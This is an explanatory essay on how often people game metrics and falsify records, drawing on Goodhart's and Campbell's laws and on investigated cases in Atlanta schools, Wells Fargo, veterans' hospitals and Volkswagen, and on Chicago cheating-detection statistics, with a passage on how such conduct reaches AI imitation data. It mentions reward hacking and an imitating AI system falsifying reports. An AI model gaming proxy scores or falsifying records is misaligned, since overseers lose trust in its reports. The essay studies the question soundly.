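# How often people game metrics and break rules, and how much of it reaches the data that AI systems imitate

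## What metric gaming is, and why its frequency matters for systems that imitate people

Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

Metric gaming means raising a measured indicator without the improvement it stands for. It happens in schools, police departments, employment offices, factories and armies, and social scientists were already writing about it in the 1950s. It now also matters to people who build AI systems, because many of those systems begin by imitating what people write and do. If people often game the numbers that others judge them by, we should expect a good imitator to do some of it too. How much depends on how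 often people do it and how much of it reaches the data. Nobody appears to have measured that overall share. Existing studies give rates for particular groups, such as teachers, bank staff or laboratory volunteers, and these rates differ partly because the studies used different methods.

### Distorted effort, loophole use and falsification

The mildest form is distorted effort, in which people do real work but direct it at whatever gets counted. Teaching to the test is the standard example. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes how opponents of high-stakes testing worried that teachers would drill for the exam, or drop subjects such as social sciences to make room for reading and mathematics. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gathered older cases in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they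 handled, they rushed through interviews and placed people badly. When it rated them by placements, they concentrated on clients who were easy to place and neglected those who most needed help. A Soviet nail factory would make its largest nails if its target was set in tons, and its smallest if the target was a number of items.

Loophole use means keeping to the letter of a rule or request while defeating its purpose. Young (2025), in *Goodharts law or duck shoving*, gives a hospital example. A surgical department has six months to treat a patient, and when the six months run out it sends the patient back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the clock. Every entry in the file may be true and the department meets its target, but nobody has operated. (Young's post is an anecdote on a personal blog. It illustrates the manoeuvre and is no evidence of how common it is.)

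Falsification is entering or reporting something one knows to be untrue. A teacher who erases a pupil's wrong answers after the exam and fills in the right ones has falsified the answer sheet. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) presents a statistical method for finding Chicago classrooms where a teacher or administrator had probably done this.

Distorted effort is generally lawful, and many people would not call it gaming. Loophole use is often lawful too, though when a case comes to light, the two sides tend to dispute whether the rule, properly read, allowed it. Falsification breaks the rules of nearly any institution, and it can be a crime when money or safety depends on the record.

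Real cases are harder to classify. The Texarkana contractors did not have to enter any false answers, and they argued that they had delivered the agreed goal of higher scores on that one test. Most observers still thought it a scandal, but Campbell noted that people were still arguing over a similar practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. A researcher's definition of gaming can greatly change the measured rate. Among the same teachers in the same year, a survey that counts teaching to the test can find a far higher rate than one that counts altered answer sheets. Most of the studies that yield a usable rate concern loophole use and falsification, which are the core of "metric gaming". Distorted effort is a borderline case because the work is real.

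### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which Campbell published in December 1976, contains the best-known general statement about metric gaming. The more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell offered this as a pessimistic law for "at least" the United States and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. A version of the paper was presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974.

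Campbell compared vote counts with the census in Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. In his view, how a number is used predicts corruption better than how well officials guard it.

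Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, had made a narrower point about money. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year, once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". A first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), evidently Goodhart's own, describes the remark as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he also called it a throwaway line.

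The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about audit in British universities, that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version, which follows the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin (as McIntyre (2000) notes), is shorter and more general than Goodhart's. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers interested in open science, is broader still. It defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, whether or not the measure is a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think people may have broadened the term so much that it has become ambiguous. They add that Campbell's version arguably came first.

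Chan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, separates the two in a line: Goodhart is about the value of a measure, Campbell about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. The practical upshot is that a Goodhart failure needs no cheat. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, go through four mechanisms that can produce one:

- Regressional: a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less good, on average, than their height suggested, because height and skill correlate imperfectly.
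- Extremal: a correlation that held over the ordinary range may fail when somebody pushes the measure far outside it.
- Causal: carrying an umbrella does not make it rain, however reliably umbrellas and rain go together.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure on purpose.

People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean the adversarial mechanism, the only one of the four that amounts to metric gaming. From the start, Campbell's law was about people under pressure.

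Neither law specifies how often people game metrics. Campbell's has the form "the more, the more", and Goodhart's uses the words "will tend to", so both give only the direction of the effect. Both are compatible with one in a thousand officials manipulating figures under pressure, or with half of them doing so.

### How systems learn from what people write and do

Imitation data is text or recorded action that developers train a system to predict or copy. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the first and largest batch is the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly raise the probability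 of the token that actually follows, and repeats this process for trillions of tokens.

The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the continuation that actually appears in the text. Suppose that 1,000 hospital reports in the corpus open identically, and that 970 of them then give the true waiting time and 30 a false one. If a model gives the false continuations a combined probability p, its average penalty for that choice is −0.97 ln(1 − p) − 0.03 ln p, which is smallest at p = 0.03. Pretraining therefore moves the model towards the rate of false reports in the text, without checking whether any sentence is true. Real openings are rarely identical, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests, which shifts the probabilities again.

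A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, which developers use to train a system to do it the same way. The recording pairs what the person saw at each moment (a screen, the view from a camera) with what they did (a click, a turn of the wheel). Much as with text, the system learns to predict what the person did from what they saw. For example, a customer-support worker might close unsolved tickets on Friday afternoons to reach a weekly quota. The recording shows an open ticket and then a click on "resolved", but not the customer who has to write in again on Monday. A system that copies the recording faithfully learns to close tickets without solving the customer's problem.

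The base distribution of an imitated source is the set of probabilities with which it takes each possible action. The source may be a group of people, or a pretrained model that stands in for them. Some proposals for making AI systems safer would keep a system near such a distribution to avoid reward hacking, the machine counterpart of metric gaming. Developers select and train systems on a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system that searches hard for the highest score may reach it by means its designers did not intend. Ordinary human behaviour looks safer. For example, a proposed system called a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the best-scoring action.

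Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be fine. They also ask where a "trusted" distribution would come from. The frequency of gaming among people matters because the random pick is only reassuring if rotten apples are few. A faithful imitator of hospital clerks will seldom falsify waiting-time reports if one in a thousand of the clerks' reports is false, but if one in five is false, it will falsify about as often as they do, through accurate imitation rather than reward hacking.

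### What a rate is a rate of

The rate of gaming can be measured per person, per year, per record, or per occasion on which gaming was possible and would have been rewarded, and the choice of denominator can decide the result. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurs in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. If the yearly rate is 4.5%, the share of classrooms with cheating at least once in ten years could be higher.

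If 4.5% of classrooms cheat each year and the years are independent, about 37% cheat at least once in ten years (1 − 0.955^10). If the same classrooms cheat every year, the share is still 4.5%. If 9% of classrooms have a teacher who cheats in a random half of all years, and the rest never cheat, the yearly rate is again 4.5%, but just under 9% cheat at least once in ten years. The same yearly rate could therefore mean that more than a third of classrooms cheat at some point, or that a small group cheats repeatedly.

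Changing the unit can raise or lower the rate further. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheating teacher alters five answers on each of ten answer sheets, in a class of 25 pupils who sit a 40-question test. That makes 50 false answers out of 1,000 in the classroom, and about 0.2% of all answers across the school system. Now suppose that only one classroom in four faced stakes high enough to make cheating worthwhile, and that all the cheating happened there. The yearly rate among those classrooms would be 18%.

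A system that imitates people learns from individual records or actions what tends to follow in each context. A teacher who cheated once in a decade also contributes nine clean years to the data, so the 37%, which counts classrooms over ten years, would badly overstate how often a copy of these teachers cheats on an average occasion. The 0.2% understates the rate if the system will work mostly where a target is close and nobody is checking. The useful rate for that setting is how often people cheat on occasions when they are tempted. That rate is also probably the hardest to get from field data, because somebody would have to count the temptations that people resisted.

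### What happens, what gets recorded, and under what name

Prevalence is the true share of people, records or occasions involving the conduct, whether or not anyone notices. The detected rate is the share that somebody catches or proves, and it is usually lower. The Chicago figure is therefore a minimum. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), a short summary of the research, reports the economists' caution that their method catches only the most obvious of the many ways to cheat.

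Three quantities matter for imitation data: how often people game metrics or break rules, how often that conduct gets into a record, and how often the record shows it for what it was. Police statistics illustrate how much these can differ. Some American cities evaluated their police by clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, and officers could raise it by not writing down a complaint, or by writing it down only once they had solved the crime. Both methods leave a gap in the data instead of a record of the gaming. Campbell called such evasions hard to check, since no independent record of the complaints exists.

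He also described a trade that did leave a record. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed those other burglaries. Police recorded each confession as a solved burglary, and only Skolnick's book and the writing that draws on it describe the confessions as gaming.

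A model trained on all of this cannot copy an omission that left no trace, though it may learn the false picture that the omission creates. In the training data, the confession is one more example of how a case file reads, with no sign that anything is wrong. Skolnick's account describes the trick with disapproval, so a model might learn from it how the trick works, that people condemn it, or both.

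The third quantity is not always the smallest. One scandal can generate thousands of articles, court filings and forum arguments, while many quiet falsifications leave only plausible figures. A count of texts about cheating is therefore a poor guide to how much people cheat, and can be too high or too low. Detection also doesn't determine whether a case becomes public. An employer may prove a case and keep the file confidential, and someone who was never caught may describe what they did anonymously online. The three quantities are closest where investigators have examined an institution's own records, taken testimony from the people who made them, and published the findings.

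## Investigated scandals in schools, banks, hospitals and car making

Official investigators can find out things that surveys and laboratory experiments cannot. They can demand files, question staff who risk their jobs or prosecution if they lie, and compare what people recorded with what they did. Their findings are harder to turn into a rate, because investigators go where somebody already suspects trouble and count whatever serves the inquiry, such as schools, dismissed staff or bank accounts. Four well-documented cases allow at least some arithmetic: Atlanta's public schools, the American bank Wells Fargo, the US veterans' hospitals and the carmaker Volkswagen.

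### Altered answer sheets in Atlanta

Every spring, pupils in grades 1 to 8 of Georgia's public schools took a multiple-choice exam, the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test. The results helped decide whether a school had made the yearly progress that federal law required. Beverly Hall, who became Atlanta's superintendent in 1999, added further targets. Each school had to reduce the share of pupils who failed to meet the standard and raise the share who exceeded it. If a school succeeded, its target went up the next year. The district based each target on the previous year's scores, although different children would take the test.

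If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee, including bus drivers, got a bonus of $50 to $2,000. At the district's annual celebration in the Georgia Dome, the school's staff sat on the floor, while staff from less successful schools sat in the top stands. Principals had three years to meet their targets, and Hall replaced 90% of them during her tenure. In *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, the governor's special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, thought the bonuses gave little incentive to cheat and put far more weight on the fear of dismissal and public ridicule. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils had scored badly.

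The most elaborate cheating was at Parks Middle School. A teacher there slit the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests and resealed the wrapping with a lighter. After the pupils took the exam, he and a growing group of colleagues changed wrong answers to right ones. The testing coordinator would not have allowed it, so the principal found ways to get him out of the building, once by taking him to a "retirement lunch". In the principal's first year, the share of eighth-graders who reached the standard in mathematics rose from 24% to 86%. At another school, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011), the principal wore gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints on the answer sheets. Other teachers cheated on a much smaller scale, using their tone of voice to give away the right answer as they read the questions aloud to six- and seven-year-olds.

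Cheating also led to more cheating, because the district set each target from the previous year's scores. False scores raised the next year's target, and teachers then had to falsify more to meet it. Wilson and colleagues traced misconduct back to 2001.

The newspaper first reported improbable score gains in December 2008. The state then had its testing contractor scan the 2009 answer sheets of every elementary and middle school in Georgia and count the erasures that changed a wrong answer to a right one. The contractor flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. The governor, Sonny Perdue, rejected the district's own inquiry and appointed the special investigators in August 2010. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Perdue's successor, Nathan Deal, published their main findings in July 2011 in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school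 probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011). The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and concluded that 178 educators were involved, 82 of whom had confessed.

Forty-four out of 56 is 79%, but 79% is not the rate for the district. As Education Week (2011) reported, the investigators concentrated on schools where the erasures were almost impossible to explain innocently. Ninety Atlanta schools had given the test. If the 34 that nobody examined were all honest, the district's rate was 49%. They may not all have been honest. At Jackson Elementary the erasures had raised no alarm, and the investigators went in only because they had heard of possible cheating. They concluded that two teachers there had cheated. (Both count among the 82 confessions, although they said they had stressed the right answers by accident.)

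The rate also depends on the standard of proof. At least one person confessed in 30 of the 44 schools. In another eight, nobody confessed and the investigators named only the principal.

| Schools counted | Number | Share of the 56 examined | Share of the 90 tested, if the other 34 were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All where investigators found cheating | 44 | 79% | 49% |
| Without those where they named only the principal | 36 | 64% | 40% |
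| Only those where somebody confessed | 30 | 54% | 33% |

Even the lowest figure is very high, but it is a rate per school, and one cheating teacher is enough to put a school in the count. Calculating a rate per teacher would require knowing how many staff handled the tests. The figure of 178 would also be a poor numerator, because it includes 38 principals, some of whom the investigators blamed for cheating they should have known about.

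Some of those principals disputed the accusations. About two years after the findings, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the district had given administrative jobs to four of the 38 principals. In settlements with three of them, the district conceded that it could not produce admissible evidence of wrongdoing, and it told the fourth much the same by letter. Their lawyers argued that the investigators had misused the erasure statistics, because teachers had told pupils to narrow down the choice by marking answers they knew were wrong and then erasing the marks, which would leave many innocent erasures. Michael Bowers, one of the investigators, replied that strong statistical evidence of cheating at a school was reason enough to hold its principal responsible.

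The lawyers' explanation does not fit well with what happened in 2010, when the erasure findings were public and the state sent monitors to some schools. At Parks, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5% to 4%. Several principals suggested that the publicity had made children afraid to erase. But the investigators pointed to a principal whom the district had moved that year to BEST Academy from Cook Elementary, where they had found organised cheating. At Cook, now with monitors and a new principal, flagged classes fell from 40.7% to 5%. At BEST, which had no monitors, they rose from 3.9% to 19.4%. Fear of erasing would not explain that rise, though this is only one transfer, and the investigators themselves wrote that the principal had "apparently" carried his methods with him.

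The erasures are good evidence that adults tampered with tests at many schools, but much weaker evidence of which adults did it. The number of people implicated shrinks as the standard of proof rises. Prosecutors indicted 35 educators. Of those, 21 pleaded guilty, two died before trial, and a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported when the case ended. In total, 32 people were convicted, or 18% of the 178. The criminal count is probably too low, since Perdue had wanted teachers who testified honestly to escape prosecution. The last five defendants gave up their appeals in July 2024 and apologised in exchange for staying out of prison, so the convictions stand. *The Case of Shani Robinson Wrongly Accused of Cheating in Atlanta* (Ravitch, 2024) defends one of the five, a teacher who maintained that prosecutors had misused a racketeering law.

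### Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo the indicator was the number of products branch staff sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, spoke of "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to reach their goals. Rankings circulated daily and monthly. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800.

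Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, describes conduct ranging from distorted effort to falsification. Bankers held back accounts in December so they would count towards a January sales campaign. They sold customers second and third accounts they didn't need. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Some staff opened accounts for customers without asking them.

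The bank checked the quality of new accounts by tracking the share into which customers put more than a token sum, and it made this funding rate a condition for some bonuses. Staff gamed this check too. Some moved a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, or paid in their own money and took it out again, a practice the bank came to call simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank's survey callers could not reach dissatisfied customers. One regional head told a subordinate to aim only for the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, because insisting on more would reduce sales.

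People inside the bank knew about this long before the public did. An internal investigator wrote in 2004 that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The *Los Angeles Times* brought the practices to public attention in late 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. The wider scandal broke in September 2016, when the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators. The board learned only then that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's size in 2018 and lifted the cap in June 2025.

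The directors blamed the sales model. Goals were too high, managers pressed staff to meet them, and the bank's decentralised structure let the Community Bank's leaders resist scrutiny. The lawyers read 1,341 records of staff who had left after investigations. Most of those staff had admitted misconduct, and they cited sales pressure much more often than bonuses. The lawyers acknowledged that this may have been partly self-serving, since blaming pressure looks better than admitting greed. They had chosen a cross-section of records rather than a random sample, and had deliberately included more managers than their share of the dismissals.

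There are two objections to this account. First, the directors were overseeing an inquiry into a failure that had happened under their own board, and their findings were kinder to the board than to the executives, who they said had kept it poorly informed. The shareholder adviser ISS was more critical of the board, and that same month urged investors to vote against 12 of the 15 directors for failing to oversee the risk. Second, lawyers for Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank and who declined on legal advice to be interviewed, rejected the attempt to blame her. Neither objection much weakens the description of what happened in the branches, because it rests on the bank's own files and matches what the bank later conceded. In a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in 2020, the bank accepted that unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts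 or products without consent or under false pretences.

The bank dismissed about 1% of the Community Bank's staff each year for such violations. Dismissals totaled some 5,300 over about five years, which implies a workforce of roughly 100,000, in line with the figure that the chief executive, John Stumpf, gave to Congress. At least 30% of the staff left every year, so something like 250,000 people must have worked there at some point in those five years. The detected rate per employee was therefore about 2%, rather than the 5% that comes from dividing total dismissals by 100,000.

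Stumpf and Tolstedt found the yearly 1% reassuring because it seemed to show that nearly everybody behaved well. Another executive called it "mind boggling" that the number was so low. The directors pointed out that the 1% covered only the people the bank had caught, and that a new 1% each year adds up.

A second rate is the share of the bank's accounts that were possibly unauthorised, which was about 2%. The consulting firm PwC reviewed 93.5 million accounts opened between May 2011 and mid-2015 and identified about 2.1 million (2.2%) as possibly unauthorised. Most of these, 1,534,280, were deposit accounts that showed signs of simulated funding, and the rest were credit cards. In August 2017 the bank announced the results of a wider review of 165 million accounts, going back to 2009, which raised the total to 3.5 million (2.1%). Both totals are counts of suspicious patterns, so they may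 well include accounts that customers had agreed to, and they leave out unauthorised accounts that fitted no such pattern.

The rates per employee and per account both come out near 2%, but this is probably a coincidence. If the dismissed staff had opened all of the first 2.1 million accounts, each would have opened about 400 on average, which is possible for people who were meant to sell nine products a day. But many of the dismissals had nothing to do with customers' consent, and some were for minor violations such as taking credit for a colleague's referral. It is more likely that many offenders escaped dismissal, that PwC's screen flagged many genuine accounts, or both.

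A broader definition, which counts unneeded accounts as well as unauthorised ones, gives a much higher rate. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then climbed above 95% by 2016 as the bank eased its goals and policed sales. If customers in 2012 wanted accounts about as often as customers in 2016, more than 15 in every 100 new accounts in 2012 would not have existed without the sales pressure. This is a rough inference, because there are many reasons for leaving an account empty, but it suggests that pushy selling was several times as common as outright falsification.

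### Waiting lists at veterans' hospitals

In 2011 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national system of hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, set a target of 14 days for an appointment and made waiting times part of managers' performance reviews. It measured each wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen, which a scheduler typed in. A scheduler could find the first free slot, perhaps three months away, offer it to the patient, and enter that day as the desired date. The computer then showed a wait of zero. Some clinics also kept patients on unofficial lists, where their wait was not counted.

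Samuel Foote, a retired doctor from the Phoenix hospital, took the story to the press, and it became a national scandal in April 2014. That May, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checked the waiting times of 226 patients in Phoenix. According to the hospital's data, they had waited 24 days on average for a first primary-care appointment, but the inspectors found an average of 115 days. They also found about 1,700 veterans waiting for such an appointment who were not on the official list. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the inspectors published these figures.

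Inspectors went to Phoenix because of the allegations, so its figures have the same weakness as Atlanta's 44 out of 56. The department's own audit is more useful here. In May and early June 2014, its auditors visited 731 hospitals and clinics across the country and interviewed nearly 3,800 staff. Among the schedulers, 13% said a supervisor or someone else had told them to enter a desired date other than the one the patient had asked for, and 8% said they had used alternatives to the official electronic list.

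The auditors went to suspected and unsuspected sites alike, so the 13% does not share the weakness of the Phoenix figures. But it counts schedulers who said they had been told to enter false dates, and does not show how many obeyed or how often. Some may have mistaken a clumsy explanation of a confusing field for such an instruction. Others had good reason to keep quiet, because their own department was questioning them in the middle of a scandal. Schedulers who falsified dates on their own initiative would not be counted. The true share of schedulers who entered false dates could therefore be above or below 13%, and the audit does not give the share of appointments with false dates.

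### Volkswagen's emissions software

To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car stays within a limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs, in a laboratory test with a fixed driving pattern. Around 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that a new diesel engine they were developing could not meet the tighter American limit and still satisfy the company's other demands. They wrote software that detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

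A small outside study exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the limit, and the researchers published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015.

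The regulators' first notice covered about 482,000 four-cylinder diesel cars that Volkswagen and its sister brand Audi had sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Nobody has published a full count of the people who knew about it. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress in October 2015 that a couple of software engineers were responsible. That was too low, since the company's guilty plea in 2017 involved supervisors as well, and in May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

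The rate of cheating at Volkswagen is very different when counted by employee than when counted by car, however many people were involved. The company employed about 600,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of them took part in the deception or knew of it. Then one employee in 10,000 was involved, while every car in the American model range in question was rigged. If 600 people had been involved, the rate would still be one employee in a thousand.

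Volkswagen is an extreme case because software repeats one decision in every copy. The same happens on a smaller scale when somebody writes a template, script or instruction that others follow, as when supervisors told schedulers what to type. A system that learns from records learns from all the copies, however few people made the decision, so a survey of Volkswagen's staff would have been almost useless for predicting what its test results contained.

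### How selection distorts the rates

Anyone who works from scandals will tend to overestimate how common gaming is, and Georgia's figures give a rare chance to see by how much. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, or 58%, more than a fifth of the classes had suspicious erasures. The contractor applied the same test to about 1,800 schools elsewhere in the state and found 54 like that, or 3%. For Georgia as a whole the share comes to between 5% and 6%. A reader who knew only Atlanta and took it as typical would have overestimated the state's rate about tenfold. (These are shares of schools with suspicious patterns, so neither figure is the prevalence of cheating.)

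Inside an institution that investigators have picked, the error often runs the other way, and the count is too low. Wilson and colleagues believed that far more educators had cheated than they could name. Wells Fargo's managers counted only the staff they caught. The two errors can't be assumed to cancel out, and the size of each is usually unknown. Institutions that hid their cheating successfully produce no case file, and they may differ from the exposed ones in the respects that matter, for example by falsifying less at a time. The exposed ones also get the news coverage that language models learn from.

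Case files are much better evidence of how cheating happens than of how often it happens. They leave little doubt that staff will falsify records for years when they think honest figures will cost them their jobs, that supervisors sometimes organise the falsification, and that staff can also game a second indicator meant to catch it. The claim that pressure caused the cheating is somewhat weaker, though investigators of both the Atlanta schools and Wells Fargo made it. It relies heavily on the accounts of people who had been caught and were explaining themselves. Every Atlanta school had the same system of targets, yet the investigators found no cheating at one of the schools they examined, Morris Brandon Elementary. Many banks and hospitals also set hard targets, and nobody has counted how many avoided scandal because their staff behaved honestly.

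Changes over time within a case are more informative. At Wells Fargo, allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 as the goals became harder to reach, then fell after the bank eased the goals. The bank also began to monitor its staff more closely at about the time of the peak, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the goals from the effect of monitoring. The Atlanta transfer provides clearer evidence about monitoring and about one principal, but little about targets, because both of his schools had them.

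All four cases also came to light partly because the falsification was so large. One Atlanta class was 53 standard deviations above the state's average for wrong-to-right erasures. A teacher who corrected two answers on a few sheets would have stayed well under the threshold of three standard deviations and given investigators no reason to look into the class.

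## Statistical traces and independent audits of official records

Investigators went to Atlanta and Phoenix because somebody had raised an alarm. Researchers can avoid that bias by searching a whole population's records for statistical signs of falsification, or by choosing records without waiting for a complaint and checking them against a second source. Either method gives a rate that includes people nobody suspected. But researchers rarely get confessions, so the rate depends on an assumption about how honest records would look.

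### Answer sheets in Chicago

The estimate that adults cheat in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year comes from this kind of search. Jacob and Levitt obtained every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000, a multiple-choice test with one reading section and three mathematics sections. After dropping very small classes and pupils with missing scores, they had more than 40,000 classroom-years, or about 5,000 classrooms a year. They built two indicators of cheating from the answers and scores, because they never saw the paper forms and so could not count erasures as Georgia's contractor did.

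One indicator picks out scores that jump and then fall back. Pupils who have learned more than usual keep most of the gain the following year, while pupils whose answers a teacher corrected have nothing to keep. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its average gain, compared with other classes in the same grade, subject and year. They then ranked the gain that the same pupils made a year later, and combined the two:

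SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.5. If an excellent teacher lifts her class to 0.95 and the pupils make an ordinary gain the next year, the class scores 1.15. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71, near the maximum of 2.

The other indicator measures how odd the answers are. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's earlier and later scores and background to estimate how likely that pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question. They then ranked the classes on four measures and added up the squared ranks:

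- the least likely block of identical answers that any group of pupils in the class gave to consecutive questions
- how closely the pupils' answers matched across the whole test
- how much that matching varied between questions, since a teacher who corrects only some questions makes the class agree on those and leaves the rest alone
- how often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere who had the same total score.

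In one suspect class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test, where the questions are hard. The class had made 1.7 years of progress since the previous test, compared with a city average of 0.9, and its scores fell the next year. The few pupils who did not share the identical answers made normal gains in both years.

An honest class can land at the top of either ranking by luck, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classes that were extreme on both and subtracted the number they would expect by chance:

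estimated cheating classes = N(both) − N × S × A

N is the number of classes, and N(both) is the number above the cutoff on both indicators. S and A are the shares of honest classes above the cutoff on SCORE and on odd answers. Nobody knows which classes are honest, so the researchers estimated S from classes whose answers were only slightly odder than average (the 50th to 75th percentile), few of which should have cheated, and estimated A in the same way. Suppose, to use invented figures, that S is 3% and A is 4%. Among 1,000 classes, chance alone would put 1.2 above both cutoffs. If 13 classes are above both, about 12 of them probably cheated, and an accusation against any of the 13 would be right about nine times in ten. Stricter cutoffs make each accusation more likely to be right but miss more classes that cheated.

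Jacob and Levitt tried nine combinations of cutoffs. The estimates ranged from 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one section of the test, and from 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one of the four. That comes to roughly 200 classrooms a year. (Their later summary of the result, like the one from NBER, gives the range as 3–5%.)

The estimate assumes that the two indicators would be nearly unrelated among honest classes, even at the extreme end. They are nearly unrelated over most of the range, where classes with moderately odd answers are hardly more likely to show a jump and a fall than classes with ordinary answers. The share of classes showing a jump and a fall then rises steeply among the few percent with the oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt conceded that if something innocent links the two indicators only at that end, their count of cheating is too high.

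To test the procedure, they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, and it found no cheating. They also simulated cheating by altering the answers of real classes. With six answers corrected for half the class, the strictest cutoffs caught more than 50% of crude cheating and over a third of the more careful kind. With three answers corrected for a quarter of the class, they caught less than 4%. They simulated excellent teaching too, and when the gains were mid-sized, the procedure flagged less than 3% of the good teachers as cheats. When the gains were enormous, it flagged nearly 40%, but only about one class in 1,000 makes a gain that large.

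A classroom that Jacob and Levitt flagged for odd answers in one subject was 9.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged in that subject the following year, against a base rate of 1.1%. The pupils themselves hardly showed odd answers again the next year in another room, though one would expect them to if they had been copying from each other.

The estimate is a minimum partly because it leaves out whole categories of conduct. It would not capture teachers giving pupils extra time. The researchers also excluded classes where almost every answer sheet ended in a long row of Bs, a sign that a teacher had filled in the blanks or told the pupils to. They thought this was common, but a teacher could defend it as good test strategy.

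The stakes rose from 1996, when the district began putting a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could close a school that failed to improve. Soon afterwards it began to hold back pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who missed a minimum score. Averaged over all classes, the rise in cheating after these reforms is too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise was concentrated in weak classes. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, cheating on a given section rose by 0.43 percentage points with the probation policy and by about 0.65 with the promotion rule, which are large increases from a base of 1.1%. Strong classes showed no significant change. Teachers also seem to have changed whose answers they corrected, favouring their better pupils before the reforms and weaker ones afterwards, when a few more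 marks could decide whether a pupil moved up a grade. Teachers gained little money from any of this, and the district had not closed any elementary schools under the policy.

### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, who ran the Chicago schools, read this work and invited the two economists to choose classes for the district's yearly retests. In spring 2002, three to four weeks after the official test, central office staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) compares five groups of these classes. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale it uses.

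| Group | Classes | Gain in reading on the official test | Change in reading on the retest | Change in mathematics on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
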